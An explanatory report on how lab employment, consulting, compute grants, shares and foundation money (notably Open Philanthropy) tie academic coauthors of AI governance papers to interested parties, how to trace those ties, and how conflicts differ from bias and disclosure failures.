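# Funding ties and conflict-of-interest disclosure in AI governance papers by lab and university authors

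## What lab–academic governance papers are and what a conflict of interest is

A lab–academic governance paper proposes how governments or companies should govern AI, and its authors include at least one employee of an AI lab and at least one person at a university. An AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. Governments read these papers as expert advice. Academic coauthors are those who give a university affiliation, whatever other posts they hold. Some of them also have links to the labs whose regulation they write about, or to foundations that take a side on that regulation.

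*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) is a well-known example. It gives ten recommendations for making AI developers' claims about their systems easier to check, including outside auditing, rewards for people who find flaws, and sharing information about AI incidents. The paper grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, and its title page lists staff of OpenAI, Google and Intel alongside researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and other universities.

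*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) covers "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general models that could endanger public safety. Its 24 authors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities, think tanks and a law firm, called for safety standards, registration and reporting requirements for developers, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly by licensing.

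### Why labs and universities write together

Lab employees know things that outsiders don't, because they have trained large models, seen tests fail and watched what happens after release, and little of this is public. When Brundage and colleagues recommended that a lab measure in detail the computing power used in a single project, they needed coauthors who knew how such projects run.

Computing power gives academics a reason to cooperate with labs, since few universities can afford the hardware needed to train and test large models. According to Brundage and colleagues, this gap limits what people outside industry can check and is one reason many academics have moved to labs. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes experts who constantly join corporate labs and return to universities. Coauthors at labs and universities are therefore often former colleagues.

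University coauthors add credibility. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that much of the public does not trust the organisations leading AI development to regulate themselves, and a plan for regulating labs signed only by lab employees would face that distrust. The academics gain readers in return. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* reports that a university paper on generative AI had a less than 2% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with around 9% for a corporate paper. Those figures cover generative AI research in general, so they are only a rough guide to how a lab coauthor affects a policy paper's citations.

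The 2020 report shows why this credibility needs checking. In arguing that governments should pay for computing power at universities, it calls academics "financially disinterested parties" who could verify what labs claim. One paragraph earlier, it notes that industry sponsors generously support some academic labs. Both statements can be true of different academics, so the description has to be checked for each person.

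### How the papers reach governments

Publication is the simplest way for these papers to reach officials. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank where two of the authors held posts, put *Frontier AI Regulation* on its website on 6 July 2023, and OpenAI published the abstract on its own site. An official could come across the same text as a think-tank paper or as a company paper.

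The other route is through the authors themselves. By October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a coauthor of the 2020 report, belonged to the UK government's task force on frontier AI, as the blog Making Science Public (2023) noted. That month the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for its AI Safety Summit, thanked eight expert reviewers, including Bengio and Sara Hooker. Hooker had signed both example papers, from Google Brain in 2020 and Cohere For AI in 2023. The discussion paper's notes twice cite a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all of whom the 2020 report lists at OpenAI (Hadfield also at the University of Toronto).

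California followed a similar pattern. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked three research leaders for a report on governing generative AI, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out the following June. Markus Anderljung, Bengio, Brundage, Hadfield and Helen Toner, who had each signed one or both of the example papers, reviewed the draft. The report's reference list includes a 2024 proposal on reporting by frontier developers that four of the 2023 authors helped to write. Overlaps like these mean that one person's ties can bear on several official documents, though they do not prove that either paper changed a government's position.

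### What a conflict of interest is

The standard account of conflicts of interest comes from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, who wrote *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) for doctors and medical researchers. In his account, a primary interest is what the professional is there to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. A secondary interest is something else the professional stands to gain, such as money. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which judgement about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes the definition in full.

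Medicine adopted Thompson's definition with a useful change. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report on medical conflicts, requires only that the circumstances create "a risk" of undue influence. Thompson's "tends to" can sound like a statement about what usually happens, while "risk" makes it clear that a conflict can exist before any undue influence has occurred. The Office of Research Integrity's *RCR Casebook*, US government teaching material for researchers, also uses the "risk" wording.

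The primary interest in a governance paper is sound advice to the public and its officials. Secondary interests include salary, share value, the next grant, continued access to a lab's models, reputation and loyalty to colleagues. The Office of Research Integrity finds non-financial conflicts throughout academic research, but rules concentrate on money. The National Academies committee explained this focus by saying that money is easier to measure and regulate fairly, and did not think it more corrupting than other motives. The committee considered most secondary interests legitimate and objected only when they outweigh the primary one.

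The National Academies committee grades conflicts of interest by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews the work.

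Policy papers score high on several of these criteria. Their authors choose the question, the options and the emphasis, whereas a clinical trial follows a protocol. The consequences can affect a whole industry. Independent review is often limited. For example, Brundage and colleagues state in an appendix that their 2020 report as a whole had no formal peer review.

### Ties, conflicts, bias and disclosure

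Arguments about funding often go wrong because people use one word for four different things.

| Term | Meaning | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | A job, consulting role, grant, computing credit, shareholding or similar link between an author and an organisation with a stake in the paper's subject | Public records, or the author's own statement |
| Conflict of interest | A situation in which a secondary interest could bias judgement about the primary one | An assessment of the situation: the tie, the subject and the author's role |
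| Bias | A secondary interest did shift the advice | Evidence about the advice itself, seldom conclusive |
| Failure to disclose | The paper omits a tie that it ought to report | The text of the paper, set against the records and the venue's rules |

A tie may be direct or indirect. An indirect tie runs through an intermediary, such as a foundation that funds the author's institute. Four kinds of support matter most here:

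- Lab funding is money that a lab pays to a researcher or a university, as salary, grant, gift or fellowship.
- A compute grant is free or discounted computing power, model access or usage credits; Brundage and colleagues point to schemes run by Google, Amazon and Microsoft.
- Consulting is paid work for a lab by someone who is not on its staff, like that of Yonadav Shavit, listed at Harvard in the 2023 paper, whose footnote there records work done as an independent contractor for OpenAI.
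- Open Philanthropy money comes from a large US grantmaker, since renamed Coefficient Giving, that is a major funder of research on AI safety and governance; it often reaches an author through an institute.

Evidence of these ties appears in different places. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identifies industry ties from authors' affiliations and the funding statements in acknowledgements. Neither source would normally reveal an author's shareholdings.

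A tie to a lab can be too slight or too old to create much of a conflict. Few readers would discount a paper because a professor who worked on it spent one summer at a lab fifteen years ago. There can also be a conflict without any tie to a lab. The last of the ten recommendations in the 2020 report is that governments should give academic researchers substantially more computing power, which would benefit the group its academic coauthors belong to. That does not make the recommendation bad, and there is a serious argument for it, which is that outsiders cannot check labs without hardware.

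Bias is much harder to show than either. On the National Academies' account, a conflict exists whether or not the person gives way to it. The committee advised against looking into motives case by case, because outsiders can rarely infer them and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Asking the author does not help much. In *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest*, Harsha summarises Archon Fung and Thompson's discussion of officials who answer such questions by pointing to their own honesty. These officials may be sincere, but people deceive themselves about their motives. A paper can also be biased without being inaccurate, for example by leaving out an option that its sponsor would dislike. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* raises the concern that industry's incentives can affect which questions researchers think worth asking.

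The National Academies committee argued that many people affected by a professional's decision cannot judge it, and that those who can may do so too late. This was its reply to the common objection that readers should judge the argument and ignore who paid for it. The objection has more force for policy papers than for drug trials, because a policy paper's reasoning is on the page and does not depend on unpublished patient data. But readers cannot see what the authors left out. Brundage and colleagues narrowed their subject in steps, from trust in AI development generally to claims that someone can verify. They had a good reason, which was to stay within their expertise, but readers know about the narrowing because the authors chose to describe it.

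Disclosure is separate from bias. An author can report every tie and still be biased, or leave out a tie that had no effect. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that five of a policy article's seventeen authors had undisclosed for-profit affiliations, including a vice-presidency at Meta and several start-ups that those authors had co-founded. This showed that readers had not been told about these ties, but it did not show that the article's advice was wrong.

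### Three invented cases

A law professor on half-time leave at an AI lab earns half her income there and coauthors a paper in favour of licensing large AI models. Her tie to the lab is direct and current. The conflict of interest is serious because the money is a large share of her income, the relationship is close, and she has wide discretion over what the paper recommends. These facts don't show whether she is biased. It is even unclear whether licensing would help or hurt the lab, since it would cost the lab money but might also keep smaller rivals out. The paper discloses the job if it names both employers, but not if it names only the university, even if her personal web page mentions the lab. Her dean's approval of the leave settles a separate issue, whether she gives the university enough of her time, which the National Academies committee calls a conflict of commitment.

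Suppose a doctoral student works at an institute that gets a third of its budget from a foundation that also funds campaigns for stricter AI rules. The student has an indirect tie to the foundation, perhaps without knowing it. The conflict is mild because the National Academies committee is less concerned about money that supports a whole institution under its own oversight than about money paid to an individual, and because a junior coauthor usually has little say over a paper's conclusions. It is more serious if the student's next contract depends on the grant being renewed, or if the student is the lead author. Whether the student must disclose the grant depends on how far the venue's rules extend beyond an author's own funding.

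A researcher who left a lab two years ago for a university post but kept shares worth several years' salary still has a conflict of interest. A rule that helps or hurts the lab could change the value of the shares, and the National Academies committee singles out equity because it can rise sharply in value. Listing the researcher as "formerly at" the lab would disclose the old job but not the shares, which are the larger interest. The conflict remains even if the researcher publicly criticizes the lab, although readers may well take the criticism as a sign of independence.

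### Why it matters to an official

Officials rarely have time to study a long technical proposal, so they rely on who signed it. Suppose twelve lab employees and twelve professors all favour licensing. If the professors reached that view separately, their agreement adds evidence beyond the lab employees' support. If six of the professors receive a salary from a lab, the official has fewer independent opinions than signatures, and can find this out only if someone has reported the ties.

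A known tie to an organisation is a reason to read more closely any recommendations that would help or harm that organisation. It is a poor reason to dismiss the whole paper, since inside knowledge is much of what makes joint papers useful. Conflict-of-interest rules can be too strict as well as too lax. Harsha recounts an example from Fung and Thompson of an education economist who was barred from working on federal student loan policy because she had a student loan.

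Official documents do not always give readers the information they need for this. Bommasani and colleagues write that the scholars who helped with the California report did so in their "own, independent capacity". In context, the phrase means that the report does not represent the positions of their universities. It does not address ties to companies. The list of reviewers gives an institution for nearly everyone but none for Brundage, so someone who read only that list would not learn that both example papers had listed him as affiliated with OpenAI.

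## Finding academics' ties to AI labs

A search for ties starts with the paper and moves outward, because the records closest to the paper are the quickest to read and the easiest to match to the right person. The searcher should check every academic coauthor in the same way, including those whose conclusions the searcher likes, because otherwise the results will mostly reflect whom the searcher suspected.

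### Where to look, and in what order

1. The title page and its footnotes come first, down to the last superscript. Anderljung and colleagues give Gillian Hadfield four affiliations, of which three are in Toronto and the last is OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues list Jasmine Wang at McGill University and the Montreal institute Mila, with a footnote about work done partly while at OpenAI.
2. The acknowledgements may name funders. Those at the front of the 2023 paper thank 35 people for feedback and name no funder, which leaves open who paid for the authors' time.
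3. An author's CV and university page usually list grants, fellowships and outside posts by year. Departments announce awards too. UBC Computer Science's *Google Academic Research Award* (2025) is a short notice of this kind, with fields for the date, the organisation and the recipients.
4. Some labs publish lists of the researchers they fund. Google gives each winner's name, university and project title, though not the sum.
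5. Labs often publish a technical report when they release a model, and some of these reports credit outside testers and advisers by name.
6. Bibliographic databases such as Web of Science and Crossref collect the funding statements of published papers. They don't contain money that an author never acknowledged. They can turn up a grant that the author acknowledged in a technical paper and left out of a policy paper written the same year.
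7. Company records come last because they are slow to use and patchy. The British register, Companies House, names directors and lists shareholders, whereas US states generally keep no public record of who owns a private company.

For each tie, the searcher should record the organisation, the kind of tie, the start and end dates, the amount and the source. Saving a copy of the source page also helps, because labs revise their programmes and the terms that applied when a paper came out may no longer be online.

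### Jobs and dual appointments

An academic who works for a lab, either on leave from the university or alongside teaching, receives a salary and often shares. Such a job is usually among the most valuable ties, and it is the easiest to find because it normally appears on a CV even when the paper leaves it out. The pay is seldom public. Titles such as "visiting researcher" or "adviser" don't show whether a post carries a salary or how many hours it takes, so the searcher should record the title as given and leave the sum blank.

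Lab jobs also restrict what people can publish. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, write that technology companies generally bind their scientists with extensive non-disclosure agreements and require approval before they publish. When someone works for both a university and a lab, it therefore matters whether a governance paper counts as university work or lab work, and a title page that lists both affiliations does not show which it is.

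Lab fellowships fall somewhere between a job and a grant. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that provides a stipend, mentoring and about $15,000 a month for computing. Mentors pitch projects in line with the company's research priorities, and fellows choose and shape them. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, so author footnotes will identify many of them, but the others may mention it only on a CV.

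### Consulting and contract testing

A lab might hire a consultant to write a legal analysis or to test a model before its release. The contract normally requires confidentiality, so a tester may know something about the model that is relevant to a policy paper but be unable to include it.

Consulting is hard to trace because neither side usually announces the contract or the fee. Without the footnote in the 2023 paper, readers would have seen Yonadav Shavit's Harvard affiliation but not the contract with OpenAI. Many universities require staff to report outside work, and in the United States, state records laws sometimes let outsiders request the forms from public universities.

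Some testers may value access to unreleased models more than any fee. Anthropic excludes these models from its free credit programme for scientists and reserves them for a very limited number of testing partnerships. An academic in such a partnership has a tie to the lab whether or not the lab pays them.

### Research grants and gifts

A grant pays for a project that the researcher has described in advance, and the funder often wants reports on it. A gift supports the researcher's work with few or no obligations. The same programme can award both, as Google's does for academics. Google places no legal requirements on winners of its unrestricted gifts after selecting them. If a project must use a specified product or method, the winner has to release the resulting software and models openly, unless the winner and Google agree otherwise. Google scores all proposals partly on how well they fit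 its research interests, so it has more say over who gets a gift than over what the winner then does.

In the first cycle of these awards, in 2024, Google funded 95 projects by 143 researchers, with up to $150,000 for each recipient. In 2025, it lowered the maximum to $100,000 and paired each winner with a sponsor from its research staff. Both calls described in My Research Connect's *Two Calls Launched Under the Google Academic Research Awards for 2026* concern quantum computing, so the 2026 round is unlikely to fund many people who write about governance.

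Google also funds academics early in their careers. Its engineers and researchers chose more than 50 assistant professors at 27 US universities, and the company gave each of them $100,000 in unrestricted funding. Its doctoral fellowships for 2026 pay up to $85,000 a year. According to Grainger College of Engineering's *2026 Google PhD Fellowship Program*, a notice for students in Illinois, anyone who already has a comparable award from industry is ineligible, so a Google fellow is unlikely to have a second large company fellowship.

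OpenAI's best-known grants for academics went to technical safety research. *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced a $10 million programme, in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for work on keeping superhuman AI systems safe. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. A Northwestern University notice to its researchers, titled *OpenAI*, gives the deadline as 18 February 2024. Because Schmidt was a partner, a searcher should not attribute any of these grants entirely to OpenAI.

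A newer OpenAI programme, announced in *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), comes closer to policy. The company committed $5 million in September, with up to $1 million per project, partly to help answer questions that policymakers and regulators face. Grantees must send OpenAI an interim update in early 2027 and a final report, but they do not have to publish anything. OpenAI may prefer projects that involve ChatGPT, and it considers how well a proposal complements its internal research. It also judges whether a project can produce trustworthy findings, regardless of whether they favour AI companies. The announcement does not give OpenAI a right to review papers before publication, but the company may add terms in grant agreements, which outsiders seldom see.

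Applicants for the teen grants must tell OpenAI about their financial relationships and industry funding. The company may therefore know more about an academic's ties than readers of their papers do.

Labs also pay academics indirectly, through pooled funds. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, those four companies and several philanthropic donors have supported a fund of more than $10 million since October 2023. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first, and the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, including the University of Toronto and the California Institute of Technology. The Forum is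 using the remaining money for narrowly scoped projects.

Lab money can reach academics through a government grant. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The Institute lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers, along with governments and foundations. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's share at $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. Business Today (2026) dates the commitment to 19 February. OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection process and that the proposals had already been through expert review. An author who thanked only the Institute for such a grant would be telling the truth, but readers would not learn that labs had contributed.

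### Compute grants and special model access

A lab that gives a compute grant gets research on its products and some goodwill in return. The sums are often small. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after 12 months, for research on subjects such as safety, fairness and misuse. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* tells researchers who need more to apply again and describe their progress. The credits are tied to one account and one institution, so an academic who changes university must reapply. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research papers about its models and does not ask to approve them first.

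Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* dates the company's research access for safety researchers to 2022, before Claude was commercially available. By the time Anthropic published *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, it was receiving thousands of applications a month and reviewing them on the first Monday of each month. A separate programme for scientists offered up to $20,000 in credits over six months. In 2026 Anthropic opened that programme to more fields and raised the limit to $50,000 per project.

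The rules of Anthropic's science programme, updated in August 2026, show what a lab may want in return for support. Recipients let Anthropic use their names, photographs and biographical details in promotion, worldwide and permanently. They also take part in surveys and interviews, and the company may publish anonymised findings from these. Anthropic can change or cancel the programme at its sole discretion. The rules give it no right to review recipients' papers.

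It makes more sense to record free subscriptions separately from research grants, if at all, because a search that treated them alike would soon find ties almost everywhere. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that the offer runs through 2027 and that each academic can invite four collaborators, so it could reach half a million people. Anthropic opened 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists the same year. One scientist's plan can cover up to 25 lab members, according to the University of Rhode Island.

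Early access to unreleased models is much scarcer. In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for it. Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), researchers with access could use the models only for safety research and could not share their access. The company could review their prompts and the model's outputs, and could end access without notice, but it did not require feedback.

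### Why access can bind more than its cash value

Suppose an academic wants to recommend a rule that a lab will dislike. One rough measure of the pressure not to is the expected loss, Δp × L, where L is what the academic would lose if the lab's support stopped and Δp is how much the recommendation raises the chance of that. The table uses an invented Δp of 10 percentage points for each of three academics.

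The first academic has $1,000 in credits for a model that anyone can buy. The second has $1,000 in credits for an unreleased model, and a doctoral student's work for the year depends on that access. That year of work is worth $85,000 if valued at the most that Google's doctoral fellowship pays. The third has already spent a $100,000 unrestricted gift and hopes for another.

| Support | Cash value | Loss if it stops (L) | Expected loss (0.1 × L) |
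|---|---|---|---|
| Credits for a public model | $1,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Credits for an unreleased model | $1,000 | $86,000 | $8,600 |
| Unrestricted gift | $100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

The academic with the unreleased model is under nearly as much pressure as the one with the gift, though a hundredth as much cash is involved. The figure for the gift may even be too high. Google can't take back an unrestricted gift because it dislikes a paper, so the academic can lose only the chance of a second one. If that chance was only 5% to begin with, the expected loss is at most $5,000. Former holders of Google's doctoral fellowship can't apply for it again, so they have no chance of renewal to lose. This calculation leaves out gratitude, which a large gift may create whether or not another could follow.

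The effect of a lab's support depends on whether the academic can replace it. Anthropic tells scientists who can't wait for its monthly review that they can buy credits in the meantime, but they can't buy access to an unreleased model. Researchers who study how to break a model's safeguards depend on the lab even when they pay. Anthropic does not exempt recipients of its science credits from its usage policy for this work, and it may act against accounts with too many violations.

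Researchers have lost access to company data on a large scale before. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how most social media companies gave researchers extensive access to data in the mid-2010s, and how technology companies now restrict the data that policy research needs. The terms make it possible for an AI lab to cut off an academic for criticising it, though none of this shows that one has. A cautious researcher might take that possibility into account even if no one makes a threat.

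### Shares, start-ups and job offers

Academics get shares by founding a company, advising one or having worked for one. The shares may end up worthless or worth more than an academic earns in a career, and outsiders can rarely tell which if the company is private.

A paper's title page sometimes shows that an academic also has a role at a company. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists Sanmi Koyejo at both Stanford University and Virtue AI, a start-up. The listing does not show whether Koyejo holds shares in the company. A role at a start-up is also not in itself a tie to a lab. Start-ups can be a lab's customers, suppliers or rivals, and a rule that costs a lab money may bring business to a smaller firm. The searcher should therefore record what the company sells as well as its name.

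Job offers are almost impossible to detect while an academic is writing a paper, which is when they matter most. Negotiations are private, and usually the only trace is a new post that begins after the paper has come out. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows went on to work there full time, so a current fellow has a realistic prospect of a job even without an offer. A professor who joins a lab three months after publishing may have been in talks while writing, or may have first heard from a recruiter a week after publication. The record should give the start date without guessing when talks began.

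### How the search goes wrong

The most embarrassing mistake is to attribute funding to the wrong researcher because two people share a name. Google's list of award winners includes a Wei Xu at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and many researchers publish under that name. A match needs at least one detail besides the name, such as the research field or the university at the time of the award. ORCID, which gives each registered researcher a unique number, helps when the author uses it.

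It is easy to attribute an institution's funding to the wrong people. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches NextGenAI consortium with 15 research institutions and $50M in funding* (2025) describes a programme of grants, computing and model access for universities including Harvard and MIT. University of Michigan's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research* presents it as an agreement with the whole university. Most professors at these universities probably received nothing from it. The AI Safety Fund's announcement of a grant to the University of Toronto gives the project title but doesn't name a researcher. Unless another record shows that an author received or controlled the money, it is at most an indirect tie.

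Other support never appears in public. A lab can put credits into an organisation's account without telling anyone outside. Google may pay its academic awards through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that makes grants on a donor's behalf, and a university's records might then show the fund's name instead of Google's. The right entry after a search that finds nothing is therefore "no tie found", with the date and the records consulted, rather than "no ties". Counting ties from the results also requires measuring the search's detection rate, the share of real ties that it finds.

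A search can also wrongly count ties that began after a paper was written. *Frontier AI Regulation* was published in July 2023. The AI Safety Fund began that October, applications for the Superalignment grants closed the following February, and Google made the first awards in its current academic programme later in 2024. None of these can have been a tie when the paper was being written, but Anthropic's research access had been running since 2022.

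One entry on Google's list could lead to several of these errors at once. It records an award to Kyle Crichton and Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for a project on guidance for AI safety and security. The 2020 report lists four authors from the same centre. A careless researcher could credit those four with Google money, although the award went to other people and came at least four years after the report.

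A tie that began after the paper can still matter if the academic goes on to advise a government, because it may be current when the advice is given. The searcher should then compare the tie's dates with those of the advice instead of the paper. It is also fair to send each author the list of ties found, with sources, and ask for corrections before publishing anything. The author is most likely to spot a namesake or a wrong date.

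## Tracing money from Open Philanthropy and other foundations

A search can normally establish who funded an institute, how much they gave and when. But institutes that receive foundation money seldom publish what they pay each researcher, so a search can rarely show how much of one author's salary came from one donor.

In AI governance, the search for funding ties mostly concerns Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of the $7 billion it has given away came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, as Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

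### What the grant records leave out

Coefficient Giving keeps a public database for each of its funds. According to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, these databases contain the vast majority of its grants. The organization leaves out a few grants that could endanger a grantee or undermine its work, posts the rest after some months, and sometimes groups similar grants in one entry. It stopped writing a summary page for most grants in mid-2025, so recent entries explain less about what the money was for.

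As with Google's academic awards, a grant may be paid under a name other than the funder's. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* explains that the organisation generally recommends grants, which are then paid by bodies such as the Good Ventures Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust.

A paper's acknowledgements may not name every funder. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lets institutes list it as a funder of published research in whatever way their field expects, or leave it out. Leaving it out may still break a journal's rules.

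US tax returns offer a second check, but it is slow because Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on grants, receives them six months to two years after filing. Funders who send data directly to Candid can appear as "Anonymous Funder", according to Candid's *Share your grants data*.

### From a grant to an author: the Centre for the Governance of AI

Markus Anderljung, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2021. That year GovAI left the University of Oxford and became a separate nonprofit, legally sponsored by the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to do as much good as possible. GovAI's researchers therefore counted as academics when the 2020 report came out, but by 2023 only those who also held a university post did. Open Philanthropy funded GovAI in both 2020 and 2023.

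In its report for 2021, GovAI said it had raised $3.8 million for the coming years and thanked five funders. They were Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a donor who gave through the organisation Effective Giving, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Anyone tracing the money has to look up each funder separately.

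Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to GovAI, totaling about $13.0 million. Five of them, worth $6.9 million, date from 2024 and 2025, too late to have been ties when the 2023 paper was being written. Another, for $3 million, dates from 2023 and counts as a tie only if Open Philanthropy awarded it before July, when the paper came out.

*Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)*, a page on Longterm Wiki, which copies grant records, shows that a $450,000 grant went through another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. GovAI planned to spend it on visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc. A visitor who then wrote a governance paper would have a closer tie to the grant than most of GovAI's staff would.

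The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes grants from more than one donor, so attributing all of them to Tallinn would credit him with other people's money. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* lists Tallinn as the source of $756,000 in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI* lists the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb as the source of about $17,000 in early 2021, though the site marks that entry as needing attention. EA Funds publishes a database of Long-Term Future Fund grants that gives the grantee, the sum and a summary of each project.

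The fifth donor can't be traced past the comments under GovAI's report, where a reader asked about an organisation the report had named. GovAI removed the name and explained that the original grant letter had left out the donor's wish to stay anonymous. It said the donor was a nonprofit funded from outside the AI industry. Most readers would want to know this, but they can't verify it independently.

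Grant money usually can't be traced from an institute to an individual author. Open Philanthropy described a November 2024 grant to GovAI only as $400,000 over two years for general support, which GovAI could spend on rent, events or anyone's salary. A GovAI author should therefore be listed as having an indirect tie, with the amounts and dates of the grants to the institute and the author's share left blank. Dividing the grants by the number of staff would produce a made-up figure for that share.

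Grants that pay for particular posts are easier to trace to individuals. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research group where GovAI began, received $939,263 for new doctoral positions and $4.7 million in two grants for its research scholars programmes. A CV that lists one of those posts in the years the grant covered is much stronger evidence that its holder received grant money than a job at the institute would be.

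### Sums for three institutes

FHI appears in the affiliations of many early governance papers. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to it, including one in March 2017 (*Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017) and the largest in July 2018 (*Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*). Open Philanthropy's January 2019 grant to launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was much larger (*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*).

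| Institute | Open Philanthropy grants | Largest grants with known dates |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Ten, about $13.0 million in total | $3.0 million (2023); $2.5 million (2024); $3.0 million (February 2025) |
| FHI | Eight, about $20.4 million in total | $2.0 million (March 2017); $12.3 million (July 2018); $3.1 million (2021) |
| CSET | $55 million to launch it, over five years | $55 million (January 2019) |

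CSET's funding later grew to more than $100 million through 2025, according to the title of its announcement, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *New Grant Agreement Boosts CSET Funding to More than $100 Million*. Its other funders include the Hewlett Foundation, whose *Georgetown University* records $3 million in March 2022 for work on AI and cybersecurity.

Helen Toner, who signed the 2020 report from CSET, had two ties to Open Philanthropy. She had worked there as a senior research analyst before becoming CSET's director of strategy, as Open Philanthropy noted when it announced CSET's launch grant. She also had an indirect tie through her employer, since the five-year grant was still running when the report came out.

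### Open Philanthropy and OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversaw the lab's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected to achieve more through this partnership than through the money. The grant gave it influence over OpenAI but no shares, because OpenAI was then a nonprofit.

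The announcement also disclosed personal links more frankly than most funders do. OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Hoffman (2017) criticized Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, arguing that OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement. Hoffman counted the grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy partly supported the endorsement claim in its own reasoning, since it hoped that working closely with a leading lab would make safety research look more legitimate.

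Later grants seldom come with such notices. Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees in August 2017 and took down most of the old disclosures. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says some of them seemed to intrude needlessly on people's privacy. Staff who investigate grants still report relationships internally. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, at least once a year they must update a list that covers relatives, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests. The legal team can call in an independent reviewer or take someone off a grant. This is a reasonable system, but outsiders can't see how the organisation applied it to any particular grant.

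Publishing the links is feasible, since GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, still does it. GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* notes, for example, that Daniela Amodei recuses herself from GiveWell board decisions about two people who, as trustees, help select some of Anthropic's directors.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. By then he was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, report that his work there includes the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026) found no evidence that the job had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but said no mechanism existed to prevent such influence. The latter claim goes too far, because a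 grant investigator who counts Karnofsky as a close friend or mentor is supposed to report the relationship wherever it could affect a grant.

### Investors in Anthropic who also fund institutes

Anthropic raised its first $124 million in May 2021 in a round led by Tallinn. The other investors included Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt (Anthropic, 2021). Of the five funders that GovAI thanked for that year, two had invested in Anthropic, and a third, Open Philanthropy, got most of its money from an Anthropic investor. GovAI's thank-you list alone does not show these ties. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again in Anthropic's next round, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried led.

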